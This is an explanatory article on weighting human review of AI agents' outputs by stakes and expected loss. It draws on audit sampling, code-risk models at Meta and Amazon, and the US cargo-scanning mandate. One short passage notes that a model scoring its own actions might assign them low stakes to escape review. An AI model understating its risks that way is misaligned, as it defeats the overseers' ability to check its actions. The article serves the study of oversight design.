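# Weighting human review of AI outputs by risk and value

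## What it means to weight review by stakes

Weighting human review by stakes means allocating people's time for checking an AI system's outputs according to how much harm an uncaught error in each would do. People have to choose which outputs to check whenever a system produces more than they can read, whether it is an assistant that answers customers, an agent that issues refunds, or a coding tool that proposes changes to software. A simple rule is to review a fixed share of outputs at random, say 2%. A reply about opening hours and a change to the payment system then have the same chance of being reviewed, although a mistake in the reply costs a few dollars and a mistake in the payment system may cost thousands. Weighted review makes the payment change more likely to be checked. Auditors and tax authorities have long worked this way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

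*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortage of reviewers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures come from one company that was unusually keen to adopt AI, and they don't prove that the drop in review caused damage. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, although reversals miss many defects.

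AI developers face similar pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the reviewers' workload depends on the volume of code.

Automated review fills part of the gap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them.

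*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for another remedy, limiting how much material enters review, because human review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It also identifies a problem with sorting the material instead. If people do the sorting, it uses up the capacity it was meant to protect, and if an AI does it, the sorting is subject to the AI's errors. Weighted review therefore depends on signs of stakes that are quick to check, such as the type of action or the sum of money involved.

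### The terms

An *item* is one AI output or action that a person could review separately, such as a message, a refund, or an edit to a contract. The list of items usually comes from a log of what the system did, and sampling that log cannot reveal anything missing from it. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an example from accounting, in which an auditor cannot find omitted sales by sampling the sales in the ledger and has to sample shipping documents instead. Similarly, a customer complaint that an agent never answered does not appear in the log of answers.

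An item's *stakes* are people's advance estimate of the loss that would follow if it were wholly wrong and nobody caught it. Its *expected loss* is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. An item can have high stakes but a low expected loss if the system almost never gets that kind of work wrong.

A *stratum* is a group of items that reviewers sample separately because its items have similar stakes or error rates. The *certainty tier* is the group in which reviewers read every item. An item's *inclusion probability* is its chance, fixed before the draw, of being selected for review. This probability is 0.02 for every item under a flat 2% rule and 1 for every item in the certainty tier.

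These ideas have close counterparts in the PCAOB standard. Auditors are to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose misstatement could by itself exceed the amount they will tolerate. They may divide the rest into relatively homogeneous groups and sample each. Every item in the population they sample should have a chance of being selected, because otherwise the sample cannot represent that population.

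### A constructed example

The numbers below are invented. Later calculations reuse them to show each method's effect on the same case.

An AI agent takes 10,000 actions a week, and the people responsible for it can review 200. The actions fall into three classes: routine messages (class A), refunds (class B), and changes to contracts or the payment system (class C).

| Class | Actions a week | Stakes each | Total stakes | True error rate | Expected errors a week | Expected weekly loss | Expected loss averted per review |
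|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine messages | 9,000 | $20 | $180,000 | 5% | 450 | $9,000 | $1 |
| B: refunds | 900 | $400 | $360,000 | 2% | 18 | $7,200 | $8 |
| C: contract or payment-system changes | 100 | $14,600 | $1,460,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 | $7,300 | $73 |
| All | 10,000 | | $2,000,000 | | 468.5 | $23,500 | |

The reviewers do not know the true error rates. The assumptions are that an error loses the full stakes of the item, a review costs $10, and a reviewer catches every error in what they read. The last assumption is generous. A study by He and colleagues found that about half of the pull requests it examined received human approval with no comment, and such an approval may involve very little reading.

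It is realistic to expect a small number of grave actions among many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending an email, that AI agents took through the company's public interface). The vast majority looked low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That percentage is a rough guide, because Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the ratings and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. It also counts irreversible actions, which are not necessarily the ones that would do serious harm.

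Under the flat percentage, reviewers check 200 of the week's actions, or 2%. On average, these are 180 messages, 18 refunds and 2 class C changes. The reviews cost $2,000 and avert $470 of expected loss ($180 + $144 + $146). If the reviewers instead checked all 100 class C changes and 100 of the refunds, the same 200 reviews would avert $8,100 ($7,300 + $800).

Most of that gain comes from class C. The hundred refund reviews cost $1,000 and prevent $800 in losses, so the errors they catch do not cover their cost. If the reviewers' salaries are a fixed cost, reviewing refunds is still the best use of their remaining time. But if the team could shrink, refund reviews would need some other justification.

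The reviewers can reach this ranking without knowing the error rates because the stakes differ so much. Agents would have to get more than 40% of routine messages wrong before a message deserved review ahead of a refund. Class C changes would drop below refunds only if fewer than about one in 1,800 were wrong. If the stakes were closer together, a ranking by stakes alone could easily be wrong, and someone would need to measure the error rates.

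How long a reviewer should spend on an AI draft depends partly on how scarce review time is. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which each extra minute spent checking one draft delays everything behind it. In the model, the first minutes on a draft catch the easiest errors and later minutes catch fewer. Reviewers become more selective as the queue grows, and they look harder when errors are more serious. Reviewing a flat percentage of drafts doesn't adjust for any of these factors.

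Uniform review needs no estimate of stakes, so a bad estimate cannot make it go wrong. When items are alike, a more complex method would add little.

### What the review is for

People review AI outputs for at least three purposes: to catch individual errors before they do harm, to estimate the total harm from the system's errors, and to find faults that someone can fix at the source. Each purpose requires a different sample, so a team that has not stated its purpose will find it hard to justify any sample.

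When the goal is to catch errors, the best sample averts the most loss per review. In the example, that means reviewing all of class C, then refunds, and no messages. Choosing the sample by the number of errors found would favor messages instead, since 200 reviews of messages find about ten errors, worth $200 in total. Reviewing 100 changes and 100 refunds finds only two or three errors, but their total worth averages $8,100.

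Finding an error does not always prevent the loss. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying its chance of being wrong, how readily a reviewer could repair it, and its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested the score on 720 answers built from public datasets, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone selected nearly as many wrong answers as ranking by the full score. But the full score selected about 102 wrong answers that could be repaired with the available evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

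However, more severity-weighted error went unread, because under the benchmark's own settings the easiest errors to repair were also the mildest. Park and colleagues also give no credit for stopping an answer that nobody can fix. This matters more for an agent's actions than for a chatbot's answers. A reviewer who cannot rewrite a faulty payment change can usually still block it, as the constructed example assumes.

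The sample for catching errors can't be used to estimate the total loss because it contains no messages, and $9,000 a week is lost through messages. To project from a sample to a whole, every item needs some chance of selection. In a simple example from the PCAOB standard, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and multiplies by 20 to project a total of $60,000.

The US Internal Revenue Service separates the two jobs. Its operational audits target particular returns. Its National Research Program audits taxpayers to produce a statistically valid picture of compliance, according to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Even with a good random sample, the results are limited by what the examiners can detect. B. Erard & Associates' *Compliance Measurement and Workload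 Selection with Operational Audit Data* notes that an earlier programme covered about 50,000 individual returns and still needed a substantial correction for noncompliance that the auditors had missed.

A flat 2% sample allows only a poor projection of total losses. In about 99 weeks out of 100, it contains no faulty class C change, so the projection leaves out that class's losses. In about one week out of 100, it contains one, and multiplying its $14,600 loss by 50 adds $730,000 to the estimate.

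A better sample puts more reviews where a class is large and its losses vary most, which statisticians call Neyman allocation. Under the example's true error rates, this sample would include all 100 class C changes, about 56 refunds and about 44 messages. Reviewers don't know those rates and would have to learn them as they work. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that learns where AI predictions are least reliable while allocating a limited number of human checks. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels on synthetic data, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. Its advantage was largest in constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty all varied together. How much a team gains from an uneven sample depends on how uneven its work is, and the stakes in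 the example differ by a factor of 730.

A reviewer who wants to find and fix the causes of an agent's errors needs to see those errors, preferably several of the same kind. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider the amount of misstatements and also their nature and cause, including whether they come from fraud, carelessness or misunderstood instructions.

The number of reviews needed to find an error depends on the error rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates this for a proposal to test whether researchers understand the AI-written work they approve. If 5% of cases fail, 45 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Class A also has a 5% error rate, so it needs 45 reviews too. Refunds need 114, and class C needs about 460, which is more than four weeks of reading every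 change.

So class A may be the best place to look for a common cause of errors, even though it is the worst place to catch them one at a time. Suppose that a single outdated template produces half of the faulty messages. Correcting it saves $4,500 every week from then on, while reading a message saves a dollar once. As an example of large-scale repair, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. Reviewers can find out whether a given class of AI errors has a common cause only by looking for one.

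Reviews done for one purpose can also serve another. *Closing the gap* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007) argues that the real value of random tax audits is in showing the revenue service whom to pick for targeted ones. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose cases by importance, by warning signs and at random, with some random share so that trends stay measurable. In the constructed example, catching errors and estimating the total both require reviewing all of class C, which uses half of the budget. The other hundred reviews would all go to refunds if the purpose were to catch errors, and would be split between refunds and messages if it were to estimate the total. If it were to find causes, most would go to messages, where a hundred reviews turn up about five errors to examine.

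## Estimating the stakes of an AI action before its consequences are known

In the constructed example, a routine message has stakes of $20, and a change to a contract or the payment system has stakes of $14,600. Somebody has to work out figures like these quickly, before anyone knows whether the action was right. One way is to list what the action could affect and then estimate what a complete failure would cost.

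Stakes are defined on the assumption that no reviewer stops the error beforehand. Most errors that get past review still come to light eventually, through a complaint or a bounced payment. The stakes therefore depend on how much harm an error does before someone discovers it and how much of that harm people can undo.

### The ingredients of a stakes score

A scorer can start with the money, data and systems that the action can reach under the agent's permissions. One question in Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security officers, is what actions an agent can take and on whose behalf. An agent that can only read files is less of a concern than one that can also change them. Another question in the guide is what untrusted material the agent takes in, such as outside email. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, which mostly affects the chance of a failure,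 so this question belongs in the estimate of probability, not of stakes.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy. The method includes an inventory of every action the system can cause, with limits that some mechanism outside the model enforces. These limits make an action's stakes easier to score. If the payment service rejects any refund above $400, no single refund can exceed that amount, whatever the agent requests. Telling the agent in its prompt to stay below $400 does not guarantee this.

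The number of people or systems affected can matter more than the type of action. Suppose an agent edits the template for a message to 40,000 customers, and a mistake would cost each of them $0.50 in wasted time. The edit has stakes of $20,000, which is a thousand times the figure for its class and more than that for a payment-system change. A rule that scores by type of action would still treat it as a routine message. If the log records 40,000 separate messages with stakes of $0.50 each, the problem gets worse, because a 2% sample would have reviewers read the same text about 800 times. It makes more sense to treat the template as one item and review it once, before it goes out. The team could also send it to 400 customers first and wait for complaints, which would cut the stakes of the first send to $200.

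Reversibility is hard to score, partly because it can change over time. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) first sorted actions that an AI agent might take on a phone into three levels: those a user can undo instantly, those that take several steps to undo, and those the user cannot undo without outside help. Twelve experts who discussed the scheme in workshops found it too simple. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can easily cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as a notification that the recipient has already read.

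A stakes score should record what it takes to undo an action and how long that remains possible. If that period is shorter than the time people need to notice an error, the action is irreversible in practice.

How long it takes to notice an error varies widely. Zhang and colleagues describe someone using a phone to turn off a garden watering system. If the command fails, the first sign may be a large water bill. One of their workshop participants accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice for some time, although it affected everything she did there afterwards.

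The stakes of an action also depend on what later work uses its result. If an agent enters a wrong exchange rate in a spreadsheet and forty invoices then use it, the stakes of the entry include the errors in all forty. This factor is the easiest to miss, because the record of a single action doesn't usually show what will use its result. In Anthropic's study of agents' tool calls, the researchers could judge each call only in isolation and could not reconstruct the longer sequence it belonged to.

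### Turning the ingredients into a number

For many actions, a rough formula is enough: the loss per hour times the hours until somebody stops it, plus the cost of repair. If many people are harmed, the loss per hour is the number of people affected times the hourly loss to each. Suppose a faulty change to the payment system would lose $1,200 an hour, staff would notice after twelve hours, and reversing the change would take $200 of an engineer's time. The stakes are then $14,600, the figure for class C.

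An alarm that alerted staff within an hour would reduce the stakes to $1,400 if it worked. Srivastava would first classify the consequence as if there were no safeguards, then estimate the remaining risk separately, counting the alarm only once there was evidence that it worked. Without that requirement for evidence, a team could lower its scores by listing untested safeguards.

The stakes of an action are the additional loss an error would cause, which is easy to confuse with the total value of whatever the action touches. If an agent edits the delivery dates in a $1 million contract and the worst result is a late shipment, the stakes are the cost of the late shipment, not $1 million.

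The result needs to be a number on which ratios mean something, because an action with twice the stakes should count twice as much when people allocate reviews. Dollars, hours of outage and numbers of people affected all have this property. Labels such as low, medium and high only put items in order. Many organizations nevertheless number the labels 1, 2 and 3 and multiply a score for likelihood by a score for severity. Applied to the constructed example, this gives:

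| Class | Chance of error | Stakes | Product of the labels | Actual expected loss per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine messages | 5%: high (3) | $20: low (1) | 3 | $1 |
| B: refunds | 2%: medium (2) | $400: medium (2) | 4 | $8 |
| C: contract or payment-system changes | 0.5%: low (1) | $14,600: high (3) | 3 | $73 |

The products rank refunds first and put a routine message level with a payment-system change, although the change has 73 times the expected loss. If the severity labels were 1, 10 and 100, the products would be 3, 20 and 100, and the ranking would be right. But both sets of numbers preserve the order of low, medium and high, so the labels give no reason to prefer either set. Adding severity labels fails for the same reason. With labels of 1, 2 and 3, two refunds score 4 and one payment-system change scores 3, although the refunds together have stakes of only $800.

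A team that can't estimate dollar amounts closely can use bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as $10 to $100 and $100 to $1,000. People can often place an action in a band even if they can't say whether it would cost $300 or $500. Using a middle value for each band (about $32 and $320 here) keeps the ratios between actions roughly right, and each estimate is off by at most a factor of about three if the band is correct.

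Some harms, such as an injury to someone's dignity or a loss of public trust, have no natural unit. Srivastava would have people assess these separately instead of pricing them and adding them to the financial losses. For instance, people could estimate the probability that a harm reaches a stated level of seriousness. This avoids false precision, but reviewers must still divide one budget among the different kinds of harm. The simplest solution is to put actions that could cause the gravest non-financial harms in the certainty tier and use dollar stakes to allocate the remaining reviews.

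### From stakes to expected loss

Ranking actions for review requires estimating both the stakes and the chance that each action is wrong. An action with a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $10,000, while one with a 50% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected loss of $1,000. The $10 million action therefore deserves review first, even though it will almost certainly turn out fine.

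The comparison depends heavily on the small probability. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the two expected losses would be equal, and these probabilities are very hard to tell apart by testing. Srivastava calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. By the same formula, showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Expected loss also doesn't account for whether an organization could survive the loss, so Srivastava asks for a separate estimate of the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached.

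An error does harm only if it takes effect. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance of a failure from the chance that it leads to harm:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when it occurs. Human review lowers P(H | F, A), because a reviewer can block a bad action before it causes harm but doesn't make the AI less likely to produce one.

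Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with invented figures for a lender that decides 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of applications, and the average harm costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. If people review all approvals above $10,000 and only 15% of failures take effect, the expected loss falls to $225 per application. This reduces expected losses by $1,050,000 a month, against an assumed $100,000 for the additional oversight.

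The formula is correct under its assumptions, but several of them are doubtful:

- **Harm requires a failure.** An agent that follows a refund policy exactly can still harm customers if the policy is unfair. It can also do harm because someone deliberately misuses it. In his later paper, Srivastava treats both as separate routes to harm.
- **The failure rate does not depend on the level of automation.** Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that a highly automated system may get more testing, which would lower its failure rate, or may meet more unusual cases, which would raise it.
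- **A failure that takes effect always causes harm.** They use this assumption to replace the probability of harm with the probability that the system carries out a faulty output, which is easier to measure. It overstates the risk for something like a wrong message that the customer ignores.
- **Severity does not depend on the level of automation.** The credit example uses $50,000 both with and without review. But if people review only the approvals above $10,000, the failures that get through should mostly involve smaller loans. Any scheme that reviews the costliest items first will tend to lower the average severity of the errors it misses.

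The last problem is the most important one for weighted review, because stakes and error rates usually vary together. In the constructed example, the agent gets 4.685% of its actions wrong and the average stakes are $200. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of $93,700 for 10,000 actions, but the true figure is $23,500. The estimate is about four times too high because most of the errors are in low-stakes messages, which brings the average stakes of the wrong actions down to about $50. Srivastava's later version of the formula makes this explicit by averaging severity only over cases in which the specified failure led to harm. A team can avoid the problem by calculating the expected loss separately for each class.

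Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm, then calculate a failure probability of about 0.98. This is a mistake because the $440 million is a single loss, while the formula gives an average over many occasions. A firm whose deployments fail once in a thousand could have suffered the same loss. Neither paper tests its formula against data from deployed systems, so the formula is best used to check that an estimate has not left anything out.

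### Scores for real actions and code changes

Anthropic's study is the broadest attempt to score what agents do. Claude gave each tool call a risk score from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. The highest average among the groups Anthropic lists as examples was 6.0, for planting back doors that steal access keys. Anthropic suspects that many such calls came from security tests.

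Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic treats the scores as comparative. They would make poor sampling weights because a bug fix to a live application would get only about twice the weight of a meeting reminder, whereas class C in the constructed example has 730 times the stakes of class A. Claude also could not tell whether an action was real. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading got an average score of only 2.2, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades took place.

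Zhang and colleagues compared models' ratings of an action's impact with people's. They asked 15 participants to record actions on a virtual phone that they would not want an AI to take on its own, such as changing an account password. Removing incomplete recordings left 209 to rate. Annotators classed an action as having minimal impact if they would let an AI do it without asking, moderate impact if they would want to confirm it, and significant impact if they would insist on doing it themselves. They classed about 24% as significant and 49% as moderate.

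The best of the five models tested, a version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots, agreed with the human rating 58% of the time. Rating every action as moderate would have scored 49%. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions, and one rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The ratings also measure how comfortable people are with automation, which is related to the size of a possible loss but distinct from it.

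The same study suggests that common test sets for phone agents contain few consequential actions. Annotators found that only 7.8% of the sampled tasks in one dataset and 1.9% in another had at least moderate impact. A model could do well on either dataset without being able to recognize a dangerous action.

Software companies have an advantage in estimating stakes because they can link past changes to the outages that followed. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained models to predict which code changes would cause a severe incident. The model in use at the time was a simple statistical one based on features such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them, and whether the code belonged to a critical service. On historical data, the 5% of changes it rated riskiest included 18.7% of those that caused severe incidents.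 The riskiest 10% included 27.9%, and the riskiest half 84.6%.

Meta trained a language model on past changes, then on examples labeled by whether they had caused incidents. At the 10% level, it found about 42% of the changes that caused incidents, 1.5 times as many as the statistical model. Without the second round of training, it found fewer than the statistical model, apparently because general knowledge of code was a poor substitute for the company's own record of what had gone wrong.

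Meta first used these scores to decide which changes to hold back during sensitive periods. Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that it would previously have delayed, with minimal impact on its services. It now uses the scores to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that combines fixed rules, the risk score and a review by a language model. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if its risk score is in the lowest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for changes from automated sources with a good safety record.

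RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. These rates do not show that automated review is as good as human review, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. The 50% limit also seems permissive, because in the earlier results the safer half of changes still accounted for about 15% of severe incidents. However, RADAR has other checks, and Meta has developed the score since those results.

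Meta's score predicts the chance of an incident, not how severe it would be, so it is closer to an error rate than to a stakes score. RADAR deals with stakes mainly through fixed rules that send some kinds of change to a person regardless of score, including changes to code subject to US financial-reporting law. For weighted review, a team would need to combine the predicted chance with a separate estimate of the loss.

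Other companies that try to build such a score may not have enough incidents to learn from. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a study at Amazon's Prime Video that began with 377 incident reports in which a code change was to blame. The study kept only the 149 changes it could link to an incident with high confidence, along with 2,831 changes that had caused no incident. About 5% of changes at Prime Video led to an incident. A business with rarer failures would need many more changes to collect as many examples, and the failures it most wants to predict may not have happened yet.

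### Who assigns the score

Fixed rules take little effort to apply and give consistent results, which an agent's arguments can't change. They fail when their categories are too coarse, as with the template that counts as a routine message. Before Meta had a statistical model, its experts listed the parts of the code they considered risky, and the company held back any change to those parts. Abreu and colleagues report that the lists needed constant updating and also caught harmless changes, such as an edit to a comment in a sensitive file.

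The model that takes an action has the most information about what it is trying to do, but a misunderstanding that leads it to the wrong action can also lead it to misjudge the stakes. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will rate deleting it as harmless. To avoid review, a model might also give its own actions low stakes scores.

A second model may not share the misunderstanding, and it can score every item. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a simple version. A language model trained on past changes reads a new one and answers 0 or 1 to whether it could cause an outage. The software uses the strength of the model's preference between the two answers as a continuous risk score, and each team can choose the score above which a change needs further review. This score again measures only the chance of an outage, not its size.

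Two models may also underrate the same actions. Suppose that the acting model underrates 10% of dangerous actions and the second model underrates 20%. If their mistakes were independent, the two would underrate the same action in only 2% of cases. Srivastava points out that without evidence of independence the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and at 10% the second model would catch none of the acting model's mistakes. Models with similar training seem especially likely to make the same mistakes.

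People know things about the business that are not in the log, such as which customer is about to renew a contract. But they do not have time to score every item, and they disagree about basic properties of an action. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two trained annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, although they agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time.

People can reasonably set the dollar figures for each type of action and have fixed rules apply them, using facts that the software can check, such as the number of recipients. A second model can then look for items that don't fit their type. If it can only raise scores, its mistakes waste some reviews but do not remove any item from scrutiny. Too many false alarms would still take reviews away from other items. A score that is too low makes an item less likely to be reviewed and makes any total projected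 from the sample less reliable.

### When nobody can estimate the stakes

A common objection is that some actions are too new, or their effects too distant, for anyone to estimate the stakes. A model trained on past incidents has little relevant data when an agent does something for the first time. Some harms also take a long time to appear. Zhang and colleagues mention a screenshot of credit card details, which does no harm until somebody finds it, perhaps years later. On this view, it is better to label the stakes "unknown" than to give a dollar figure, because people will treat the figure as a measurement.

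Reviewers have to choose which actions to check before they know the consequences. Giving every action the same chance of review treats their stakes as equal, which is also an estimate and usually a bad one. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk analysis as support for decisions under uncertainty and gives the example of a homeowner in an earthquake zone. The homeowner can't know when the next earthquake will come, but can still weigh the frequency and severity of earthquakes against the cost of a stronger house.

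Choosing what to review also takes less information than the objection assumes. In the constructed example, reviewing a refund averts $8 of expected loss, so an unfamiliar action with a 0.5% chance of error should come before a refund if its stakes are above $1,600. People may not know whether a failure would cost $50,000 or $5 million and still be confident that it would cost more than $1,600. If they are also unsure of the error rate, they can repeat the calculation with a lower one, such as 0.1%, which raises the threshold to $8,000.

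A numerical estimate of the stakes should be the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probability, not the most likely loss. If a failure would probably cost $500 but has a 10% chance of costing $5 million, the stakes are about $500,000, a thousand times the most likely loss.

This reply works well for deciding what to review next. It works less well for estimating total losses, because the total depends on the guesses for the largest items. It also does not help with an action that everyone wrongly thinks is routine, since nobody will think to ask how bad it could be. If a team sends every uncertain action to the certainty tier, an agent that often does new things will soon use up all 200 reviews.

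In that case the team can limit what the agent can do. Srivastava's rules would not allow full deployment while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm remains unresolved, but they would allow restricted use if a tested control outside the model prevents that harm from reaching people. For example, a company whose agent makes payments in a new market could hold each transfer for a day and cap the daily total at $5,000. The company would then not need to know how much an unrestricted agent might lose there, because it could not lose more than $5,000 a day on the payments.

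## Deciding what to inspect in full: the case of cargo containers

A team that puts too many actions in the certainty tier runs out of reviewers, so it needs a rule for what belongs there. Under a PCAOB rule, auditors examine every item that is too risky to sample, such as one whose error could by itself reach the tolerable misstatement. The tolerable misstatement is the largest total error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. For AI outputs, the equivalent limit is the tolerable loss, the largest total undetected loss that the people responsible will accept.

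The standard's example depends on how large an error could be, however unlikely it is. The small items in a sample are a fair guide to the many small items left out, but they can't tell a reviewer about a very large item left out.

Suppose that the people responsible for the agent in the constructed example will tolerate $20,000 of undetected loss a week. Even if reviewers read 100 refunds, the expected loss from the messages and the remaining refunds is $15,400 a week. A faulty class C change has stakes of $14,600, which is within the limit on its own but would bring the total to $30,000, so every class C change belongs in the certainty tier. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, the tolerable misstatement for the part of an account that auditors sample should ordinarily be lower than for the whole account, to leave room for errors in the rest.

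At a 0.5% error rate, the hundred changes include at least one faulty one in about 39% of weeks. Under the flat 2% rule, nearly all the faulty changes would get through, and the team would exceed its limit about two weeks in five. Reading all hundred changes costs $1,000 and prevents this if reviewers catch every error. According to the standard, auditors can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, because they chose the wrong procedure or failed to recognize an error. If reviewers missed a fifth of the errors in class C, full review would still let through errors with an expected cost of $1,460 a week.

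This tier is feasible only because class C is small. If class C had 300 changes a week, the tier would need more than the 200 reviews available. In 2007 the US Congress ordered full inspection of a much larger class, cargo containers, which numbered about ten million a year.

### The scanning law and the system it would replace

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the response in *Supply Chain Security* (2009). The report cites studies that estimated an attack on a US port with a weapon of mass destruction would cost between $58 billion and $1 trillion. Officials considered such an attack unlikely, and GAO knew of no case of anyone using a container for one.

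A 2006 law, the SAFE Port Act, ordered trials of container scanning at three foreign ports. It called for scanning everywhere only after the Department of Homeland Security had found that the equipment worked, gave few enough false alarms and would not significantly slow trade. Congress replaced that provision in August 2007, two months before the trials began. The new rule, in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, requires every container entering the country by sea to be scanned by both an imaging machine and a radiation detector at a foreign port before it is loaded. The deadline was July 1, 2012.

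Failure to meet the old preconditions became grounds for delay. The Secretary of Homeland Security may postpone the deadline by two years at a time if at least two of six conditions hold. The conditions include too many false alarms, a significant effect on trade, and equipment that does not automatically alert staff to suspicious cargo.

The same section of the code also requires a risk-based approach. The department must screen every container to identify the high-risk ones, then scan or search all of those before they leave a US port. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency responsible, had been building such a system since 2001.

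Ocean carriers must generally send US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a list of a ship's cargo 24 hours before loading. Since 2009, importers have also had to provide ten more facts, such as the shipper's address, and carriers have had to report each container's position on the ship and a record of its movements. CBP's Automated Targeting System uses weighted rules to give each shipment a risk score from this information. CBP officers at some foreign ports ask local customs staff to examine the containers that look dangerous. The officers cannot compel an examination, but CBP can block a container from being loaded.

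Companies can also earn trusted-trader status through a program now called CTPAT. They let CBP check their security practices, and in return CBP inspects their cargo less often.

The 2016 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* describes the resulting system. CBP checked every arriving container for radiation but took X-ray or gamma-ray images of only the roughly 5% it had identified as high-risk. It opened a container if the image suggested danger or did not match the declared cargo. The 2007 law would extend imaging, the more expensive check, to the other 95%.

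### What happened at the pilot ports

Seven foreign ports agreed to take part in trials of full scanning. Five had begun by June 2009, and none of them scanned every container.

| Port | Containers sent to the US, fiscal year 2008 | Share of all US-bound containers | Average share imaged during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 0.3% | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 1.9% | 78% |
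| Southampton, United Kingdom | 20,687 | 0.2% | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 7.4% | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 9.2% | 3% |

The scanning figures come from CBP data that GAO analyzed, and those for Busan cover only two months. Weighted by volume, the five rates average about 13%. Even the low rates at Busan and Hong Kong overstate what full scanning achieved because, according to CBP officials, targeting had already marked most of the containers scanned there as high-risk.

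Part of the difference came from the terms that the large ports set. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight. Workers at both ports worried about radiation from the imaging machines, so port officials made passing through them voluntary. Singapore withdrew before its trial began, and Oman's was postponed indefinitely.

Many containers at the large ports also arrived on one ship and left on another, and CBP had no proven way to scan these. They made up about half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers and 87% of Singapore's. Smaller ports had other problems, such as at Southampton, where rain disabled a radiation detector and reduced scanning for two weeks.

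Scans did not always produce usable images. Some drivers went through the machine too fast, and one image left out a third of the container. If targeting had marked such a container as a risk, CBP would have to image it again in the United States. Anyone who counted only scans would count these containers as inspected.

### The cost estimate and the extensions

In 2008, CBP roughly estimated that scanning at every port would need 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each, or about $20 billion. GAO criticized CBP for not comparing that cost with the benefits and for never properly analyzing whether full scanning was feasible.

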